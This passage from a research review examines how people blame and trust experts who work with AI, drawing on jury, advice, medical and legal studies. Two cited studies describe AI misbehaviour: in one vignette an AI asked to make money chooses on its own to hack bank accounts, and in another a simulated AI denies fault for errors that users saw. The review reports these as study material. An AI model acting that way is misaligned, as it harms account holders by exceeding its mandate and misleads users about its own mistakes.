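*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) offers the best support for Elish's claim. In four experiments, 1,801 people rated, from 0 to 100, an employee's responsibility for mistakes in processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The employee worked with either an AI or another human, and the story left it unclear whether the employee or the teammate had caused the mistake.

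Participants assigned the employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI than when it was a human. In the experiment on other people's mistakes, the averages after a serious error were 65.6 with an AI partner and 51.4 with a human one. Participants also accepted more responsibility themselves when they imagined being the employee with an AI partner. They saw the AI as having less freedom to act, which statistically accounted for part of the difference.

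But the experiments compare AI with a human colleague, who takes some of the suspicion off the expert because either person could plausibly have caused the mistake. An AI may also reduce suspicion of the expert, just by less than a colleague would. The experiments didn't include an employee who worked alone, so they can't show whether AI adds to an expert's blame.

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, found that people assign a human a smaller share of the responsibility as the AI does more of the work. Their 300 participants read about a legal decision that gave too little weight to mitigating information. In one version, the AI only searched documents. In another, it recommended a decision that the human reviewer could revise. In the third, it did most of the analysis and the reviewer only looked for obvious procedural errors.

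| Role of the AI | Reviewer's responsibility (1–7) | AI's responsibility (1–7) | Reviewer's control (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches documents | 5.56 | 1.99 | 5.07 |
| Recommends a decision | 4.44 | 3.22 | 3.94 |
| Does most of the analysis | 3.87 | 4.76 | 3.32 |

The last row matches the situation Elish describes, in which a human signs off on a decision but does little to make it. People held the AI more responsible than the reviewer. The reviewer's responsibility fell by 1.69 points from the first row to the last, and perceived control fell by 1.75. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but responsibility seems to have fallen along with control. The AI's role and the human's authority changed together across the stories, so either could have caused the shift.

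People also blame an AI when it chooses the harmful act itself. Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people about a system that hacked bank accounts in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and it decided to hack, participants rated the AI's blame at 73.7 out of 100 and the user's at 49.7. When the user had told it to hack, they rated the user's blame at 86.7 and the AI's at 47.4.

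In another version with the roles reversed, an AI asked a human to make money, and the human chose to hack the accounts. The human's blame rating was about 94, which was 20 points higher than the rating for the AI that had made the same choice. So people hold humans to a stricter standard, but they don't automatically blame a human just for being involved. The user in these stories had no professional duty to supervise anything, and people would probably expect more of a doctor.

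In the version where the AI chose to hack, adding a company that had skipped its security tests lowered the ratings of the user and left those of the AI largely unchanged. This is a reason for caution about the medical experiments, because Bernstein's jurors could only find for or against the radiologist. They could not indicate that the hospital or the software company was mostly to blame.

Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 Americans, acting as mock jurors, two of four stories about harm involving generative AI. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the 100% again among the other three.

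About 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. They did so more often when the company had contributed to the harm than when it had not. For example, 37% of answers assigned the AI some fault in a story where it deleted business data and the company had contributed, compared with 10% in a story about a weight-loss plan where the company had not.

Removing the AI forced these jurors to reassign its share of the fault. Three of them had started with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. One gave the AI's whole share to the company. Another raised the other three shares in proportion, to 12%, 47% and 41%. The third lowered the company's share to 30%, even though the AI was the company's own, and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

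In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on some of its share. That count includes people who scaled up every share, which is little evidence of bias against the user. After allowing for this, 26 of 95 answers still shifted extra fault away from the company, to the user alone in 13, the victim alone in 10 and both in 3. Some jurors therefore did create a crumple zone, but the victim absorbed the extra fault almost as often as the user.

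One of the stories resembles expert advice. An author gives a manuscript to an editor, who puts it into an AI system that leaks it. The researchers designed the story so that the author would bear 10% of the fault and the editor and the company 45% each, and the jurors' final averages were close to that. The editor's share is substantial but not excessive, since the editor chose to hand over the work.

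What people know about the error may explain much of the disagreement between these experiments. When nobody can tell who caused it, as in the loan stories, people tend to blame the human more. When the story makes clear that the AI did the work or chose the harmful act, they blame the AI more. A client who can't check the advice often won't know who caused an error, and may blame the expert by default. Beliefs about AI matter too. In *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, Gonzalez, Amo and Smith found that people who believed in perfect automation blamed a human analyst less and the AI more.

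### Less blame and continued trust

When people blame an expert more, they often also see the expert as less competent. In *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid* (Pezzo, Nash and colleagues, 2021), people gave a physician high ratings after a bad outcome if the physician had consulted a diagnostic aid and followed it, and low ratings if the physician had consulted it but ignored it. Not consulting an available aid did not significantly lower ratings of the physician's competence.

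A physician who skipped the aid because he didn't trust it was rated lower than one who skipped it because he thought he already knew what it would say. Clients seem to accept an expert working without an aid more easily when it looks like confidence in the expert's own knowledge than when it looks like distrust of the machine.

Whether leniency preserves trust probably depends on the reason for it. If even a good AI got the case wrong, people may decide that it was hard. An error in a hard case is weak evidence about the expert's skill, so a client who accepts this excuse has little reason to leave. The radiologist whose jurors heard about the 1% false omission rate might keep most of his patients' trust, even though the statistic was misleading.

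Alternatively, people may excuse the expert because they see the decision as the AI's. Liu and Li's participants saw the decision as much less the reviewer's own when the AI did most of the analysis (3.88 out of 7) than when it only searched documents (5.66). This can protect the expert from blame, but people who forgive an expert for only repeating what the AI said may later wonder why they need the expert.

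Experts who reject correct AI advice are likely to be blamed more and trusted less, because the AI's correct answer shows that the error was avoidable and the decision was plainly their own. Reading the case before seeing the AI's advice may help with both blame and trust.

Even where AI reduces the damage from an error, using it could lower trust in an expert overall if it also lowers trust when there is no error, because errors are rare. In a hypothetical example, using AI lowers trust in an adviser by 2 points in every session that goes well and reduces the loss of trust by 10 points in every session that goes badly. If she makes mistakes in 5% of sessions, the average effect per session is a loss of 1.9 points and a gain of 0.5. The ultrasound technician would fare better, because his ratings were higher with automatic AI even when he made no mistakes.

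## Experiments that follow trust over several rounds

In both of Kim and colleagues' experiments, people rated the expert once, after a single session. Those ratings can't show whether Alex would still think less of Sophia next term or would forget the mistake as soon as another schedule went smoothly. To find out, researchers have to measure trust before an error, just after it, and again after the expert has had a chance to make up for it.

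### One bad recommendation in three rounds

Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, tracked trust in investment advisers over three rounds of an imaginary consultation that lasted 15 to 20 minutes. The participants were 294 South Korean adults who had invested in funds. Half had a human financial expert as their adviser, and half had an AI "robo-adviser".

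The first recommendation turned out well for everyone. In the second round, 194 people learned that their fund had lost money, while the other 100 got good advice again. Half of the 194 then read an explanation of the loss, which covered causes such as a decline in biotech and too much money in one place. In each round, participants rated their trust, satisfaction and intention to keep using the adviser on seven-point scales.

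The loss lowered trust by about 0.95 points relative to the group that got good advice throughout (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.17). The drop did not differ significantly between people with a human adviser and people with the robo-adviser, so the data don't support Han and Ko's conclusion that trust in AI is especially sensitive to errors. The result is therefore directly relevant to human experts, although the "human" was only a description attached to the advice. No participant had a human adviser who used AI.

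This adviser's error also differed from Sophia's, which broke a definite rule but did no harm. The adviser did harm, but may not have broken any rule, since a sensible investment can lose money. Part of the fall in trust may be due to the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in judgments of doctors.

### Recovery with and without an explanation

| Group | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 |
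|---|---|---|
| Good advice throughout | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Loss, then an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Loss, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

By the third round, all three groups trusted the adviser slightly more than at the start, though the rise in the group without an explanation was not quite statistically significant. Trust recovered faster than the earlier example of a rational client would predict. In that example, one good session after an ordinary slip raises the chance that the adviser is careful only from 60% to 67%.

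A rating taken minutes after an error may therefore overstate how much trust an expert permanently loses. But the participants were answering the same questions about hypothetical money for the third time in 20 minutes. Trust also rose by 0.28 points in the group that never saw a loss, so some of the apparent recovery probably came from getting used to the task.

Han and Ko report that trust recovered more between the second and third rounds among people who read the explanation, and the interaction was clearly significant. The two groups had almost equal trust in the first and third rounds, so they must have differed in the second. According to the paper, participants gave their second-round ratings before anyone saw an explanation. If they actually read it first, the explanation made the initial fall smaller. Either way, people who got an explanation ended with hardly any more trust than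 those who didn't. An anonymous reviewer, in comments published with the paper, also suggested that the explanation might not matter by the third round.

In a later conference abstract, Han and Ko (2026) say that explanations repaired 79% to 92% of the damage across the three measures. These figures are compatible with trust ending above its starting level if the damage is measured against the group that never saw a loss. That group finished 0.13 points ahead of the people who read an explanation, so those people had recovered about 86% of the 0.95-point fall. The same calculation gives about 84% for people who read no explanation.

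Participants who did better on a six-question test of financial literacy lost more trust after the loss and regained more afterwards. The effect was small, at about 1.5% of the variation in trust on the partial measure. Perhaps the more literate participants could see that the recommendation had concentrated the risk too much, and so didn't dismiss the loss as the kind of bad year that good funds sometimes have. If so, a client like Alex, who knows little about the rules, might react less to an error but also benefit less from an explanation.

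### When clients can check only some of the answers

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, studied how people use the answers they can check to judge the ones they can't. For example, Alex can't tell whether Sophia is right about a rule on electives, but would notice if she gave the wrong date for the start of term. The researchers showed 300 people pictures of either animals or shapes, each with a label from a simulated AI, and asked whether the label was right.

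Some pictures were familiar, such as a cat or a triangle. Others showed obscure animals, such as the markhor, or shapes the researchers had invented. Participants judged the labels on these unfamiliar pictures correctly only about half the time, no better than guessing. The odds that they accepted a label for an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high if the AI had just got a familiar one right.

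This is a small-scale version of Goldman's advice to judge experts by their track record. It works only if the expert is about equally good at both kinds of question. A client who catches an adviser getting a date wrong may doubt the adviser's knowledge of the degree rules, even though a wrong date is weak evidence about that.

The AI labelled 80% of the first ten pictures correctly, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. After the second ten, average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. Most participants then read a message in which the AI apologised, denied fault, promised to do better, or announced that its model had been updated. The others read no message, and the labels that followed were equally accurate for everyone.

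The update worked best, leaving trust about 0.7 points higher than no message did and above its original level. The apology did significantly better than the denial, but it beat no message by only about 0.3 points, a difference Pareek and colleagues do not report as significant. The promise did about as well as no message. The denial did worst, and some participants found it deceptive because they had seen the errors themselves.

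For a human adviser, the nearest equivalent to a software update may be a change that doesn't depend on her trying harder, such as retraining, or a department's decision to run every schedule through checking software from then on. Adding an AI check after a mistake might therefore repair trust better than a promise would, but that is a guess from an experiment about a machine.

Attempts to repair trust may also stop working if the errors continue. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people dealt with a robot that kept making mistakes. Apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully after three mistakes.

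### Apologising and denying

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) reports the classic experiments on repairing trust in a person. In the first, 200 students played a manager hiring a tax accountant and watched a video of her job interview. The recruiter mentions a report that the accountant understated a client's capital gains on a tax return in her last job. In one version she supposedly didn't know the tax rules well enough, and in the other she supposedly did it on purpose. She either admits it, apologises and says it won't happen again, or denies it and blames office politics.

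The table shows the ratings when the accusation was ignorance. The first two rows come from a pilot study with different students, so the comparison with the last two is only approximate.

| Stage | Competence (1–7) | Integrity (1–7) | Willingness to hire (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accusation | 5.64 | 5.32 | 5.28 |
| Just after it | 2.68 | 3.51 | 3.26 |
| After an apology | 4.56 | 5.32 | 4.56 |
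| After a denial | 4.46 | 4.27 | 4.22 |

When she was accused of lacking knowledge, an apology fully restored her integrity rating but recovered only about two-thirds of the loss in her competence rating, and a denial recovered nearly as much competence. The main advantage of apologising was therefore that it made her look honest. When she was accused of deliberate cheating, denial worked better, with willingness to hire her at 4.45 after a denial and 3.57 after an apology.

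Kim, Ferrin and colleagues attribute the difference to what people infer from a single act. People think that a competent person sometimes fails, so they don't take one failure as proof of incompetence, and apologizing for it does little harm. But they think that an honest person never cheats, so they take an admission of one dishonest act as proof of dishonesty.

In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling on whether the accountant was guilty. Denial lost its advantage when the ruling found her guilty. For the error from ignorance, willingness to hire her was 4.21 if she had apologised and 2.85 if she had denied it, and for the deliberate error it was 4.07 and 2.82. The advice to deny an accusation of dishonesty therefore applies only as long as nobody can prove the accusation.

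Neither experiment included an accountant who said nothing, so they can't show that an apology is better than silence. A chatbot study provides some evidence that it is. Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, found that after a chatbot failed to understand users, they trusted it more if it apologized or gave an explanation than if it did neither.

### Whether a corrected error is a failure of competence

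Sophia's mistake looks like a failure of competence, because she didn't know or didn't notice a rule and gained nothing from the mistake. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) separate errors of assessment, such as failing to detect a threat, from choices that have a downside, such as choosing a faster route over a safer one. Sophia's mistake is an error of assessment. By contrast, a surgeon who recommends a risky operation has made a choice, and may have nothing to apologise for even if the patient dies.

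In the combined advising and ultrasound data, errors lowered perceived expertise more than perceived integrity. An accusation of ignorance also lowered ratings of the accountant's competence more than ratings of her integrity. But her competence rating fell by almost three points after only an unproven report, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people make allowances for one bad performance. They may make allowances only after the person has responded.

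Sophia is in the same position as the accountant after a guilty ruling, because the AI flags the course in front of Alex. Denying the mistake would be pointless and would probably make her look dishonest. The accountant experiments therefore suggest that she should apologise, and that an apology would help her perceived integrity more than her perceived expertise, where she lost the most.

If Alex believes that Sophia didn't check because she expected the software to do it, Alex may see the mistake as neglect of duty, which is worse than a failure of competence. An adviser who works without the software can't arouse that suspicion. Sophia might also say that the system should have warned her sooner. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues tested only apologies that accepted all the blame, and left apologies that point to an outside cause for later research.

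### Expecting people to learn

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people thought a human forecaster was better than a statistical model at learning from mistakes. If that belief determines how trust recovers, trust in a human adviser should recover faster than trust in an AI. The investment study found no clear evidence of this on any of its three measures. The explanation's effect on people's intention to keep using the adviser did depend on whether the adviser was human or AI (*p* < 0.05), but the study found no such difference for trust or satisfaction, so the result may be due to chance.

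People don't often say, unprompted, that a machine will learn. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of apologies from chatbots, about 10% of participants' comments on a factual error and 14% of those on a made-up answer expressed a belief that the AI could improve over time. The study has no comparable figures for a human who made the same errors. When the AI in the picture-labelling experiment promised to do better, some participants trusted it more because it seemed to be learning, but one trusted it less, having "assumed it was doing its best already".

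Their much warmer response to the model update suggests another distinction, that people may think a machine improves when someone changes it, while a person improves by having made the mistake. If so, Sophia would get some credit for having been caught, because she now knows the rule. She could get less credit if Alex thinks she will rely on the AI that caught her to apply the rule next time.

### A repeated version of the advising experiment

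An experiment could test these ideas by having each student see Sophia four times.

| Session | What happens | What the ratings would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mistake | Starting trust in the adviser, the AI and the team |
| 2 | A mistake, corrected before the end | The immediate loss |
| 3 | Sophia apologises, explains or says nothing, then makes no mistake | How much trust returns, and why |
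| 4 | The AI is switched off | Whether students trust Sophia without it |

In the third session, students should rate Sophia once after her response and again after the schedule is finished. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the apology or the good schedule had restored their trust. The experiment also needs some students who never see a mistake, since trust can rise with repetition alone. It also needs versions in which Sophia works without AI throughout.

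The researchers should also ask students how likely Sophia is to repeat this mistake and how likely she is to make a different one. A student who thinks she has learned the rule would rate only the repeat as unlikely. A student who expects the software to catch every mistake might be confident in the final schedule but rate both kinds of mistake as likely.

Repeated questions can reveal to participants what a study is about, so Kim, Ferrin and colleagues took their before-and-after ratings in a separate pilot. For the same reason, some students should answer only at the end. Students should also have to decide whether to keep Sophia as their adviser or wait for another, rather than only state an intention.

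The most important addition would be to let the number of visible mistakes vary. In the single-session experiments, participants saw the mistake whether or not there was an AI. Over several years, an AI that flags every mistake in front of the client will reveal some that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. In the advising study, a mistake lowered general trust in Sophia by 20.6 points without AI and by 9.6 with automatic AI. If each further mistake lowered trust by the same amount, automatic AI would reduce trust in her more overall whenever clients without it noticed fewer than about 47% of her mistakes. This comparison leaves out the harm from mistakes that nobody catches at the time. Clients would discover some of these much later, when an apology might help her less.

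## Surveys and records of real errors

People in an experiment can say whether they would go back to an expert who made a mistake, but the experiment can't show whether they would actually look for another one. Surveys come closer because clients report what they did. Court records show who paid for some of the mistakes involving AI. Neither source has the random assignment that makes an experiment's comparisons fair, and both leave out errors that nobody noticed.

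### Patients who change doctors

In 2008, researchers surveyed 1,697 adults at seven primary care practices in North Carolina. About 16% said a doctor had made a mistake in their care, and 14% said they had changed doctors because of a wrong diagnosis or treatment. The table breaks down the share who had changed doctors by how much harm they thought the mistake had done.

| Harm reported by the patient | Changed doctors, wrong diagnosis | Changed doctors, wrong treatment |
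|---|---|---|
| None or a little | 39% | 43% |
| A lot or severe | 74% | 75% |

Sophia's corrected mistake belongs in the first row. If about 40% of clients leave after a mistake that did little or no harm, the one-point drop in reuse intention in Kim and colleagues' two experiments could mean many lost clients. But the true share is probably lower than 40%, because the patients were recalling events from as long as ten years ago, and a harmless mistake is easier to remember if it led to a change of doctor. The figures for serious harm may be too low, because the researchers recruited people who were seeing a doctor and so missed anyone who had given up on doctors.

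Patients also count as mistakes some things that a doctor might not. In follow-up interviews, one described a sinus infection that cleared up only with the third antibiotic. Another had a rash that the doctor took for an allergic reaction and a dermatologist diagnosed as psoriasis. Both changed doctors. An error in a hard case should barely lower a client's trust, but these patients could not easily tell whether their cases were hard.

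Some patients stay with a doctor after a mistake. After a routine heart test, one man's doctor told him he had recently had a silent heart attack, but the attack was an old one already recorded in his chart. The man stayed until the doctor made the same mistake again, then switched to his wife's doctor.

Shaya, Al Homsi and colleagues interviewed 27 members of the public in Lebanon for *Factors associated with the public's trust in physicians* (2019). Most said that minor mistakes didn't affect their trust in a doctor, but that mistakes leading to death or disability did. Repeated misdiagnosis could make them leave the doctor or seek a second opinion. For some, a mistake mattered less if the doctor admitted and explained it.

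This sounds more forgiving than the North Carolina figures, but the Lebanese participants were describing their attitudes, and many may not have had a particular mistake in mind. Their interviewers were second-year medical students, and participants may have felt a little awkward telling a future doctor that small mistakes are unforgivable.

The cause of an error, as well as the harm, affects whether people say they would forgive it. In *Health Plan Members' Views on Forgiving Medical Errors* (2005), 958 members of a New England health plan said whether they would forgive a doctor's error in 12 circumstances. Most would not forgive an error by a doctor who lacked knowledge (78%), collected incomplete information (76%) or was tired or distracted (68%). They were most willing to forgive when the patient had left out information. When the doctor had received bad advice from another doctor, the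 most common answer was that they might forgive.

An adviser who misses an invalid course seems to lack knowledge or care, which most respondents said they wouldn't forgive. An expert misled by AI might get more sympathy if clients think of the AI as a colleague who gave bad advice, and the mock-juror results weakly support this. But the questionnaire didn't mention AI. Its questions were also about doctors in the abstract, and people may be kinder to a doctor they know.

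A client can also stay with an expert after an error but become more careful. In interviews for *A 5‐facet framework to describe patient engagement in patient safety*, some patients who had experienced an error said it had changed little, and one had changed doctors. Another, brought up to treat a doctor's word as God's, now asks questions and writes down the answers. A survey that measured only whether patients changed doctors would count her trust as intact.

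### How patients find out, and what the doctor says

Many patients never hear about an error from the people responsible. In a survey of 2,536 American adults reported by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI, 2017), people who had experienced an error said that a health care provider or someone else at the facility had told them about it in only 32% of cases. Alex's situation, in which the mistake appears on the screen as it happens, is therefore unusual.

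Doctors seem more likely to keep a patient if they disclose an error, at least compared with being evasive. Mazor, Simon and colleagues (2004), in *Health plan members' views about disclosure of medical errors*, sent each of the same New England members one of eight versions of a story. The doctor had either failed to check for a penicillin allergy or failed to monitor an epilepsy drug properly, and the result was either life-threatening or less serious. In half of the versions the doctor accepted responsibility and apologised, while in the rest the doctor only expressed regret.

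Members who read the full apology trusted the doctor more and said they were less likely to change doctors. The full apology made them less likely to seek legal advice in only one of the four combinations of error and outcome. A later experiment showed 407 health plan members videos instead of written stories, and they too were more likely to say they would leave a doctor who did not fully disclose the error. A good existing relationship with the doctor made no significant difference, but the relationship was only mentioned in the video, so this is weak evidence against the idea that years of good service protect an expert.

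Everyone in these experiments knew about the error because the story described it. A real patient may find out only if the doctor discloses it. The experiments therefore show that an honest doctor does better than an evasive one once the patient knows about the error, but they don't show whether an honest doctor keeps more patients than one whose error stays hidden.

For *The Financial and Human Cost of Medical Error* (2019), the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state agency, interviewed 253 people who had experienced a medical error in the previous six years, either in their own care or in a relative's. The center asked about six kinds of communication, such as whether anyone had acknowledged the error and whether the care team had spoken about it truthfully. About a third had received none of the six, and about a quarter had received five or six. Only 19% had received an apology.

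About 80% of people who had received no communication still avoided the doctor at least sometimes, and about as many avoided the facility. Among those who had received open communication, both shares were between 20% and 30%. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the time since the error and the physical and financial harm it had caused.

Part of that gap may still have other causes. Doctors probably find it easier to talk openly about errors that were hard to avoid, and people who have forgiven a doctor may remember the conversation more kindly. Mazor and colleagues avoided these problems by randomly assigning participants to read the apology, but their participants had suffered no harm. Since the two kinds of study have different weaknesses and similar results, it is fairly likely that openness helps.

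The Massachusetts survey found longer-lasting damage to trust than the experiments did. In Han and Ko's investment study, trust was back above its starting level one round after a loss. In Massachusetts, according to Becker's Hospital Review, 57% of people whose error had happened three to six years earlier still avoided those involved, and 67% said they had lost trust in health care. These errors were real, and in 12% of all the cases in the survey the patient had died. But the survey probably overstates how long the effects of an average error last. Of the 988 people who reported an error in the survey's first round, the center reached only 253 for the long interview, and people who weren't much bothered by an error may have been less likely to report it or agree to discuss it.

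Who reveals the error may also matter. *Public preferences and attitudes towards the disclosure of medical errors* reports a telephone survey of 1,062 people in Iran. People were less likely to say they would make a formal complaint if the doctor who made the error disclosed it than if another doctor did, and the odds differed by a factor of almost three. An AI that flags a mistake in front of the client is somewhat like the second doctor, so Sophia might do better if she disclosed a mistake before the software flagged it.

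The ultrasound experiment gives a reason to doubt this. The technician with the reference book found his own errors, but people then rated him lower than the technician whose errors the automatic AI reported. Perhaps people see a second doctor as exposing something the first one hid, but see an AI alert as part of the equipment.

### Investors after losses and after fraud

Unlike patients' accounts, records of money moving in and out of funds don't depend on memory. In 1998, Erik Sirri and Peter Tufano reported that investors in American share funds put large sums into the funds with the best recent returns but withdrew money from the worst ones at a much lower rate.

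Staying with a manager after a bad year can be sensible, because one bad year is weak evidence that the manager lacks skill, and selling may mean paying fees or tax. Other investors may stay because they haven't looked at their returns. Real investors could therefore lose as much trust as Han and Ko's participants did and still leave their money where it is.

Umit Gurun, Noah Stoffman and Scott Yonker studied American communities after Bernard Madoff's investment fraud collapsed in 2008. In communities more exposed to his victims, people withdrew money from other investment advisers and put more into banks. Advisers who also offered services that can build trust, such as financial planning, had less money withdrawn.

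Most of these advisers had nothing to do with Madoff, so the withdrawals can't be a judgement of their competence. The withdrawals fit the accountant experiments by Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, in which people treated one dishonest act as much more revealing than one failure of knowledge. They also show that clients can punish a whole profession for what one member did. Similarly, in Massachusetts, more than a third of people who had experienced a medical error sometimes or always avoided all medical care.

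### Invented citations in court

The largest public record of experts making mistakes with AI concerns lawyers. Chatbots can invent court cases that look real, and some lawyers have cited them in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI.

The count of court decisions was about 712 at the end of December 2025, and about 90% of them were written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the count had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026).

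Most of these people may not be experts. Of 50 entries dated between 22 April and 6 May 2026, 28 concern people who represented themselves and 18 concern ordinary lawyers. The rest include a prosecutor, an arbitrator and two judges. Quoting the total as a count of lawyers' mistakes therefore exaggerates the number, perhaps by a factor of two or more.

The 18 lawyers typically had to make a modest payment or received a reprimand. Nine entries list a payment, from $1,000 to $17,200, with a median of $2,500. Four received only a warning or an admonishment, and three still had to explain themselves to the judge. In the other two cases, the court struck out all or part of the lawyer's brief, and one of those lawyers also had to take extra training. The heaviest penalty, in Alabama, came with a referral to the bar and a restriction on further filings.

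None of the 28 people without a lawyer had to pay anything, according to their entries, and most received a warning. Judges apparently expect more of a trained professional who uses AI than of a layperson who does.

Blaming the technology did not help much. One lawyer told the court that viruses and malware on his computer were responsible, but he still had to pay $1,500. Three of the 18 had used products sold specifically for legal work, and the courts fined all three. Leading AI tools for legal research produced false material 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The library also describes a new court rule that requires whoever submits a filing to verify that the authorities it cites exist.

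This is harsher than the mock jurors' slight leniency towards a radiologist who followed a wrong AI. But a lawyer can check a citation in minutes, while a radiologist has no such quick way to confirm that a shadow is a tumour. The database also can't show whether AI use made the judges stricter or more lenient, because it has no comparison group of lawyers who made the same kind of error without AI. And it covers only errors that someone caught. Opposing lawyers have good reason to check each other's citations, but patients and students usually have nobody to check the advice they receive.

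A fine shows whom the judge held responsible but doesn't show what the client thought. In three of the 18 cases, the court told the lawyer to notify the client or send the client a copy of the order, presumably because the client might not have heard otherwise. The entries don't record whether any of those clients then found another lawyer. Some clients probably suffered more than their lawyers, since a client may lose an argument when the court strikes out the brief that makes it.

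### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000 with Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Deloitte had reviewed a system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Its report cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors and made them public.

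Deloitte then issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a generative AI model for part of the work. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

The firm that signed the contract paid the refund, much as half of the 18 lawyers had to pay for their own filings. But a refund, like a fine, is poor evidence about trust. A government could accept the money and never hire the firm again, or hire it the following month because few others can do the work. The department defended the recommendations, which suggests that it still relied on the advice, but it also had an interest in not admitting that it had paid for a useless report.

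The client department had also accepted the report before an outsider found the mistakes. Much like Alex, it depended on someone else to discover the expert's error.

### What patients say about AI and accountability

For *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (2025), Berger, Håland and Solbjør interviewed 18 Norwegian men whose diagnosis had involved an AI tool that analyses scans. The men expected AI to read scans at least as well as a doctor, but still wanted a doctor to make the final decision and take responsibility for it. One said, "You would not have anybody to blame, if the machine made a mistake."

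On this view, the courts and the Australian government did what clients want when they held a human or a firm responsible for the AI's mistakes. Responsibility is a burden for the expert but can also help them, because the men trusted the AI largely because they trusted the doctors who used it.

They didn't want doctors to ignore the AI, though. One man said he would trust the health system less if his doctor dismissed something the AI had flagged and he had cancer a year later. Mock jurors reacted the same way to a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had found.

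The men also said that they would forgive a human more easily than an AI, because everyone makes mistakes. The experiments that compared a machine with an experienced colleague or a financial expert found no clear sign of this. People may want to be more forgiving of human errors than of AI errors without actually being so.

Berger and colleagues recruited men with low-risk cancer who had already agreed to the use of AI, and the AI had not failed any of them. The men mostly described good experiences with Norwegian hospitals, and several knew little about what the AI had done. Patients with worse experiences might be less willing to trust a doctor to supervise the AI.

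Other patients use AI to check the doctor themselves, a check that Alex lacks. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 people in China who had asked AI about their symptoms, and surveyed another 546. In the survey, people who said the AI's assessment had matched their doctor's tended to trust doctors more (correlation 0.44), as did people who said the AI had helped them understand the doctor's reasoning.

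One interviewee with stomach pain suspected a virus that was in the news. The AI and the doctor both thought recent meals were a more likely cause, and the interviewee trusted the doctor more afterward. This is reasonable, because two sources that agree are more likely to be right than one, unless both are prone to the same error.

The survey can't show that agreement between the AI and the doctor caused the trust. Someone who already trusts doctors may be readier to see the AI's and the doctor's answers as matching. Nearly all of the ratings rose and fell together, which suggests that some people were more positive about everything. The AI consultation and the visit to the doctor didn't have to concern the same illness. Everyone in the survey had chosen to use AI for health advice, so people who distrust it are missing.

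Disagreements between the AI and a doctor were rare in the interviews, and most people responded by asking questions or seeing another doctor. One patient did lose some trust in a doctor. The patient had radiating pain, and the AI suggested shingles, but the doctor recommended a breast examination because there was no rash. A second doctor then confirmed that shingles could cause such pain, and the examination found nothing wrong with the breast.

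The first doctor may not have made a mistake, since ruling out a breast problem could have been sensible before anyone knew the diagnosis. The patient may have shown the same outcome bias as Baron and Hershey's students, and the AI's early suggestion may have made the correct diagnosis look more obvious than it was.

Many of the people Ding and Wang interviewed also hid their use of AI, often because they feared the doctor would take it as distrust. A doctor who doesn't know about the AI's answer can't explain why it differs from the diagnosis, and may lose the patient's trust without learning what the disagreement was.
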